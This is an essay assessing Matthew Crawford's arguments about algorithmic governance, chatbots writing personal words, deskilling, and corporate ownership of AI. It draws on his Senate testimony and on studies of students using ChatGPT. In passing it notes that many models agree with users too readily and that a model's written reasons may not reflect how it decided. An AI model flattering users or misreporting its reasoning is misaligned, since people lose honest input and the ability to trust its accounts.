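*Why We Drive* ends with a discussion of "surveillance capitalism", the term Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School uses for businesses that collect data on people's behaviour to predict and steer it. On June 15, 2021, Crawford testified on this subject at a Senate antitrust subcommittee hearing on smart home devices. He told the senators that he had no expertise in antitrust and came as "a student of the history of political thought". Nine days later, The New Atlantis published an adapted version of his testimony as *Defying the Data Priests*.

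Crawford's first example was the Sleep Number bed, which comes with an app and a 16-page privacy policy that covers targeted advertising and sharing data with third parties. The company can keep using a customer's information after he cancels his account, and it ignores requests not to track him. Crawford wrote that the policy "once stated" that the bed would also transmit sound from the bedroom. He objected that the arrangement works like a one-way mirror, because the company learns intimate things about the customer but keeps secret the algorithms that use them.

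He then compared technology companies with government agencies. Conservative lawyers have long complained that agencies make binding rules without having to persuade a legislature. Crawford said the same objections apply to "algorithmic governance", his term for the power that companies and institutions exercise through automated decisions nobody has to explain.

Crawford next gave the example of a judge, who writes an opinion grounding a decision in law, precedent and common sense. He thinks this turns mere power into authority, because free people can examine the reasons and accept them. He argued that machine learning can't offer anything like this because its logic is "impossible to reconstruct even for those who built the underlying algorithms", so citizens have to trust data scientists much as people once trusted priests. He finished with the American Revolution, and asked whether the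 United States could tolerate "a rival government within its territory".

Crawford had worked out most of this two years earlier in *Algorithmic Governance and Political Legitimacy*, an essay in American Affairs. It drew on the law professor Philip Hamburger, who thinks administrative power evades the Constitution. Crawford said he was not competent to judge whether Hamburger was right, and noted that Adrian Vermeule of Harvard disagrees. He also suggested that managers like algorithms because they can buy software from an outside vendor to handle a contentious decision, and then nobody has to take responsibility. Much of the essay applies this to "political correctness", which he believes administrators use to extend their authority. His point about responsibility does not depend on that view, since a manager may just as easily hide behind software to cut benefits or dismiss staff.

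The comparison with agencies supports Crawford's argument less than he supposes. American agencies generally have to publish their proposed rules, respond to comments and defend the results in court, so they already give the kind of reasons he wants from algorithms. Private companies can say that dissatisfied customers are free to go elsewhere, but this defence is weaker the harder it is to leave.

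### Would more competition help?

Others who addressed the subcommittee disagreed. Jeffrey Westling, writing for R Street, a free-market think tank, argued that customers benefit when one company's devices work together. A Google Nest can play music through the speakers while the cameras monitor the house. A rival that makes only one device may struggle to match this, but Westling thought Congress should protect competition rather than particular competitors. He accepted that regulators should step in when a monopolist shuts out competition.

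The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain was less optimistic about competition between closed systems. In *The Internet of Things Moment*, Zittrain (2021) imagined someone who got an iPhone from her parents as a teenager. By her thirties, her photos, apps and household devices all depend on Apple, and she has to ask whether a new flat is compatible with Siri. He recalled that online services in the 1980s had also competed while locking customers in, until the internet's open protocols displaced them.

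Zittrain wanted Congress to fund the development of common standards and to reform antitrust law so that customers could choose a phone, a voice assistant and a light bulb separately. He also argued that devices should keep working when they lose their connection, and that makers of popular devices should deposit their code with a third party and post a bond, so that a non-profit could maintain the devices if the company abandoned them. In written answers to the senators, *Protecting Competition and Innovation in Home Technologies* (2021), he added that regulators could set standards for fair access to a device's basic controls.

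These proposals would help the owner of a smart bed more than Crawford's appeal to 1776 would. They would make it easier to leave a provider and would limit the power Crawford complained about at the hearing. But they would not give anyone an explanation of an automated decision, and for some decisions, such as a refusal of public benefits, there is no competing provider.

### Causes and reasons

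Crawford's statement that an AI's logic is impossible to reconstruct was too strong. In 2019 he had written only that algorithmic decisions are "often not explainable", which was more accurate. Many automated decisions come from simple scoring rules that anyone can check. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, can now trace some of the steps that lead to an answer even in large neural networks. They test the trace by altering part of the network and seeing whether the answer changes. The method works better for some outputs than for others and leaves much unexplained.

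The law also requires some decisions to be explained. European data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions, and American lenders have to give specific reasons when they refuse credit.

But finding the cause of a decision is different from justifying it. Suppose a bank turns down a loan, and an engineer finds that the applicant's postcode lowered her score. The applicant now knows what caused the refusal, but she may still ask whether a bank ought to judge her by her neighbours. Further study of the software will not answer that question, so someone at the bank has to defend the practice.

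Crawford conceded in 2019 that human thought arises from processes we can't observe, and that people deceive themselves about their reasons. He still considered "giving an account" indispensable to democracy. His position is sensible, but it means that the opacity of neural networks can't be the whole problem, because brains are opaque too, and people who lose a court case don't ask to inspect the judge's. A judge's opinion matters because the losing side can appeal against it and later courts may have to follow it. A language model can write text that reads like an opinion, but the text may not reflect how the model reached its decision, and the model is not bound by it in the next case.

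Crawford also demands reasons for too many kinds of decisions. Newspaper editors have never had to justify each front page to their readers, and it is not obvious that a company owes a written explanation for every search result. The case for requiring reasons is much stronger when a decision takes away someone's liberty, income or home.

In those cases an institution could use a machine's forecast and still require an official to decide, give reasons and hear an appeal. *The Automated Administrative State*, a law article about American agencies, similarly argues that agencies should not be denied modern technology, but should adopt tools only where doing so strengthens their legitimacy. But the official may simply approve whatever the software recommends. Crawford's remark about managers who buy software to avoid responsibility applies here, and making the software easier to interpret would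 not solve the problem. The official needs the time and authority to overrule the machine, and has to answer for the decision when she accepts its recommendation.

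## What Crawford says about AI

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. Its developers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Crawford's main essays on these models concern dangers other than unexplained decisions. In 2024 he argued that people who let a machine speak for them give up part of what it is to be human. In December 2025 he warned that a few companies may end up owning the means of thinking.

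### The wedding toast

Crawford made the first argument in *The Hedgehog Review*, a journal published by his institute at the University of Virginia. *What if AI sought not to simulate or automate humans*, a round-up of essays on AI, retells his main example. A father had a chatbot write a toast for his daughter's wedding, then abandoned it at the last moment. Crawford thinks the father was right to abandon it and tries to explain why.

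Crawford starts from the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor's view that finding words for a feeling can change how a person understands himself. For example, a man who had thought he was indignant may act differently once he decides that he is envious. Crawford calls this self-articulation, working out who one is and what one thinks by putting it into one's own words. The blogger bbowman quotes him describing it as part of "the lifelong process of bringing ourselves more fully into view".

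Crawford's next premise is that this work is central to a human life and that each person has to do it himself. A father looking for the right words has to ask what his daughter means to him. If a chatbot supplies the words, he can skip the question. Crawford borrows a phrase from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger and says something has "leaped in" for the father and "disburdened" him "of the task of being human". He identifies it with Heidegger's *das Man*, the anonymous "they" of phrases like "they say". The philosopher Talbot Brewer had called the output of language models "the statistical center of gravity" of all language, and Crawford adds that much of the language on the internet is marketing copy and the product of "PowerPoint brain". He concludes that letting a model put one's life into words is a kind of self-erasure.

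The remark about averages is the weakest part of the argument. Developers now train models to produce answers that people prefer or that turn out to be correct, so the answers need not be typical of what is on the internet. A father who typed in enough family stories might get a toast that would suit no other bride. But Crawford tells his readers to put the quality of the language aside, and his argument doesn't depend on the remark, because however good the toast was, the father would not have worked out for himself what he wanted to tell his daughter.

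Borrowed words are a harder problem for Crawford. The couple may well have married in words someone else wrote centuries ago, and few people would call that self-erasure. Crawford can't object to borrowing as such, because elsewhere he defends "settled usages and inherited forms" that save people from reasoning everything out alone. He could reply that everyone at a wedding knows the vows are traditional, and that the couple make them their own by promising to keep them. But the guests assume the father wrote the toast himself. So part of what is wrong with using the chatbot's version is that he passes it off as his own, which would be just as wrong if he had secretly hired a speechwriter.

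Even without the pretence, the father has missed an occasion to think about his daughter. "Self-erasure" is too strong a word for that, and would better describe someone who let a chatbot write his apologies, condolences and love letters for years. A chatbot may also help sometimes. A father who speaks little English could say what he feels in his own language and have a chatbot translate it, so that his new son-in-law would understand him for the first time.

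Crawford also connects the toast to what parents pass on to their children. A child is normally born into a world that earlier generations built and imagined her living in, and she learns its language from people who love her. He thinks this sense of a world "handed down in love" weakens when impersonal forces seem to determine what people can do with their lives, and that AI will make people feel even more interchangeable. He is describing a mood more than making an argument, but it helps explain why he chose a wedding, since an office memo written by a chatbot would have troubled him less, or at least for different reasons.

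### Arguing with a chatbot and writing alone

A writer might ask a chatbot for the best objections to her draft, argue with it for an hour, then close it and write the piece herself. Many people work roughly this way. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and critic of the technology industry, says in an extract published by Macmillan that he knows many writers who use chatbots as a sounding board. He doesn't do so himself, but he likes those writers' work.

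Crawford's premises give little reason to object to her. She still has to find the words, and doing so helps her discover what she thinks. Heidegger distinguished between leaping in for someone, which takes a task out of his hands, and leaping ahead of him, which helps him take it on. Good teachers leap ahead, and a chatbot that raises an awkward objection may have the same effect. Taylor also held that people work out who they are in conversation, often by disagreeing with others.

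A chatbot is an odd partner for such a conversation, though, because it has nothing at stake and many models tend to agree with their users too readily. It also determines which objections she hears first. If she answers only those, the chatbot has partly determined what her essay is about, even though she wrote every sentence. A friend of 20 years might have asked why she cared about the subject at all.

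The writer and the father differ in who does the part of the work that matters, and people disagree about which part that is. In *Should You Use AI for a Task?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier borrows a distinction between work and the gym. Someone paid to move heavy things across a room should use whatever equipment helps, but there is no point in using a forklift at the gym. He thinks students who have AI write their assignments are wasting their tuition money. The distinction is useful for homework, but a wedding toast is harder to place because the father is neither training for future toasts nor merely trying to get some words delivered.

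### Does it matter who has the skill?

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah is more hopeful in "The Age of De-Skilling", an essay for *The Atlantic* in October 2025. In the passages that Bownds selected for a blog, Appiah argues that human capability lies partly in networks of people who supply what others lack. No one person knows how to make a pencil from scratch, because it takes foresters, miners, chemists and others. If people have long depended on strangers' skills, one person's loss of a skill is not necessarily a loss to everyone.

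This is a strong point against a general fear of AI. It is weaker against Crawford's essay, because a network that can supply a man with pencils cannot supply his own opinion of his daughter. Appiah does not deny this. In the opening of the essay, reposted as *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, he calls the worry "far from fanciful" and cites children who have a chatbot summarize *Twelfth Night* and may never learn to wrestle with Shakespeare. He is most concerned about what he calls constitutive de-skilling, the loss of capacities such as judgment and imagination that make people human.

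The two therefore agree that some skills should not be handed over, and differ mainly about how many. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026), a philosophy conference abstract, tries to distinguish these skills from the rest using ideas from the philosophy of education. Using a robot vacuum cleaner or a pocket calculator seems harmless, while something seems wrong with asking a language model whom to date, or having it write one's first academic essay. It matters that the essay is the first, because a professor who has written 50 essays has less to lose from help with the next one than a student who has never had to build an argument.

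### Experiments on AI and thinking

In 2025, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology divided 54 people, mostly students, into three groups that wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. Each person wrote three essays in separate sessions while wearing a cap that recorded electrical activity in the brain. *AI and the Automation of Intellectual Labour* notes that the ChatGPT group showed less connectivity between brain regions, meaning that their signals varied together less. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in that group had trouble quoting from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

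Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session and swapped conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote alone, and their brain connectivity was weaker than that of people who had practised without help. The researchers called this "cognitive debt".

The participants' trouble quoting their essays is the more relevant result for Crawford, because it suggests that the essays never quite became their own. The brain recordings are harder to interpret. Lower connectivity may only mean that the task was easier, and it doesn't measure how well anyone thought. The last session had only nine people in each condition. The participants also wrote timed essays on set topics, which few people would regard as expressions of who they are.

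A larger experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested learning more directly, with nearly a thousand pupils practising mathematics at a Turkish high school. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than pupils with only their books and notes, but 17 percent worse on an exam taken without help. Other pupils used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers and withheld the answer. They did 127 percent better than the book group in practice, but only about as well on the exam.

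This fits the contrast between the father and the writer fairly well. People who take finished answers from a machine tend to learn less, and their learning suffers less when the machine leaves the work to them. But the experiment lasted a few class sessions and covered only mathematics. Crawford claims that people who rely on chatbots come to know themselves less well. Neither study measured this, and it is hard to imagine an experiment that could.

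### Why people might hand over their judgment

In *The Rise of Antihumanism*, which First Things published in August 2023, Crawford had already described how a whole society might lose such capacities. He argues that officials and companies justify managing people by regarding them as stupid, obsolete, fragile and hateful. Much of the essay is about Covid policy and racial politics, but the part on obsolescence is about computers.

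Crawford criticizes the computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking is a form of computation. He traces it to the years after the Second World War. He sides with critics such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who stressed that human intelligence depends on having a body and growing up among other people. He calls "artificial intelligence" "a term of mystification" because it implies both that a computer does something very like what a mind does and that a mind is a rather poor computer.

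That complaint is out of date as a judgment of what the machines can do. Language models now solve mathematical and programming problems that take people years of training to attempt. They may still work very differently from a human mind, so Crawford could be right about the theory, but "marketing hype" no longer explains the name.

His practical argument applies even if the machines are intelligent. He thinks companies and governments can rearrange the world to suit computers, so that an oversimplified account of human thought becomes more accurate. He describes a cycle in which drivers come to need their cars' alarms, and this argument extends it to judgment in general. Better machines would speed up the cycle, because people could hand over more of their judgment.

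Crawford describes the resulting dependence with the social critic Ivan Illich's term "radical monopoly", which refers to a product taking away people's ability to manage without it. Crawford defends driving in *Why We Drive*, but one of Illich's main examples was the car, which had spread cities out until people could no longer walk where they needed to go.

### Renting the means of thinking

Crawford's second main argument is about who profits from such dependence. In a paragraph of his December 2025 essay that RealClearBooks reprinted, he wrote that the business case for AI seems to rest on the hope that "it will substitute for human judgment and discretion". This continues his earlier account of the separation of thinking from doing, except that the planning department may now be a machine owned by another company. Because AI systems need huge amounts of data and capital, he expects them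 to "extend the logic of oligopoly into cognition". An oligopoly is a market that a few sellers dominate.

Crawford uses cars to illustrate the danger. According to Leithart, he cites plans by Volkswagen and Mercedes to charge buyers of electric cars a monthly subscription for the best performance, and a plan by BMW to do the same for heated seats. The heater is already in the car, but the maker still controls it, and the owner can use it only while he keeps paying. Crawford writes that whether almost anything works can then depend on "the provider and the customer keeping a good relationship". If AI develops in the same way, people will rent their tools for thinking and can lose them if they fall out with the provider.

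The heated seats also show a limit to the provider's power. BMW stopped charging for them in 2023 after customers objected to paying again for something already in the car. Drivers could also buy another brand. Similarly, someone who dislikes one chatbot can usually try another quickly, though switching is harder for a company that has built its procedures around a particular system.

Thinking also differs from the "means of production", the phrase Crawford adapts from Marx. A weaver can't weave without a loom, but people who cancel an AI subscription still have their own minds to work with. Crawford therefore needs another reason why people couldn't manage without AI. Their skills may have faded, as he argued in 2023, or competition may force them to use it. A lawyer who thinks well unaided may still lose her clients to a firm that does the same work in a tenth of the time. Competition seems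 the more immediate pressure because it doesn't require anyone's thinking to decline.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the most serious objection to the comparison with subscriptions. Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A company or university with suitable computers can then run the model itself, and the developer can't switch it off or raise the price. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis to calculate that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. A model three months behind the leaders is good enough for most purposes.

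This makes it unlikely that a few companies could shut people out of AI altogether, but it does less to change who makes the models. The largest ones need expensive chips to run, so most people who use an open model will still rent computing power. Training a new one costs far more, and open models keep up only as long as a few well-funded developers choose to give their work away. If those developers stopped, people would keep the copies they had, but those copies would gradually fall behind.

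Timcke points out in *The Enclosure of the Mind* that the models learn from books, articles, software and public discussion produced by countless people, while private companies own the infrastructure and set the prices. Open weights give the public some of the result back, but no say over the data centres. Crawford's word "oligopoly" therefore suits the production of the most advanced models better than it suits access to good ones.

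Crawford's argument is stronger in the workplace, where employees rarely choose their own software. Suppose a branch manager knows from experience which customers will pay late. Her employer needs her because that knowledge is in her head. If an AI system can extract it from her messages and records, headquarters can make the decision without her, and it makes little difference to her whether the model's weights are open. Frederick Taylor wanted to do the same with machinists' knowledge. But the technology could also help the small proprietors Crawford admires. A mechanic who works alone could use it for his accounts, correspondence and perhaps the explanations that justify the charges on his bills.

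Crawford expects AI to affect social class, institutions that claim authority from expertise, and universities as suppliers of credentials. If students can have a chatbot write their essays, employers can learn less from a degree about what a graduate can do, unless universities return to supervised and oral exams. The effect on expert authority is less clear. Leithart reports that Crawford sees AI as a challenge to the managerial experts who have dominated business and government for 80 years. Crawford complained in 2023 that such experts were replacing democratic politics, so he might welcome their decline. But if the companies that own the models inherit the experts' authority, citizens may find these companies even harder to question.

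### The Council on AI Ethics

In 2026 Crawford joined the Council on AI Ethics at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington. M. Anthony Mills, who directs the institute's centre for technology, leads the council. It has 19 members and is modelled on the President's Council on Bioethics under George W. Bush. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'* described the members as "mostly socially conservative thinkers", though Mills said they came from different and sometimes opposing traditions.

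At the launch on February 23, Crawford said he was interested in the "anthropological concerns", meaning questions about what human beings are (Gervasini, 2026). He had used the same word in the title of a May 2025 newsletter piece, *AI as an anthropological technology*. He also told the audience that "we need to put on our political economy hats", because he expected AI to intensify well-established trends.

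The theologian Brian Boyd, not Crawford, wrote the council's founding document, with contributions from Bill Drexel and Matt Elmore. The New Atlantis published it, and council members speak only for themselves. In *Off-Loading Ourselves*, Boyd calls practical issues such as job losses and bias vital but wants to begin with what it means to be human. Crawford's remark about political economy suggests he would not leave the practical issues for later.

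Appiah observed that public anxiety about AI had shifted "from apocalypse to atrophy". Crawford worries mainly about atrophy and the power of whoever benefits from it. In *The Rise of Antihumanism* he fears the people in charge of the machines, and does not discuss machines that escape human control or cause a catastrophe.

Crawford does not propose regulating AI in that essay or in his reported remarks at the launch. Nita Farahany, a law professor on the same panel, wanted the council to suggest policies that others had overlooked. Regulation is an awkward subject for Crawford. He told the Senate in 2021 that technology companies exercise a kind of government without consent, which would seem to call for public control. But the most likely regulator of AI is an agency staffed by experts, and he has spent years warning against such agencies.
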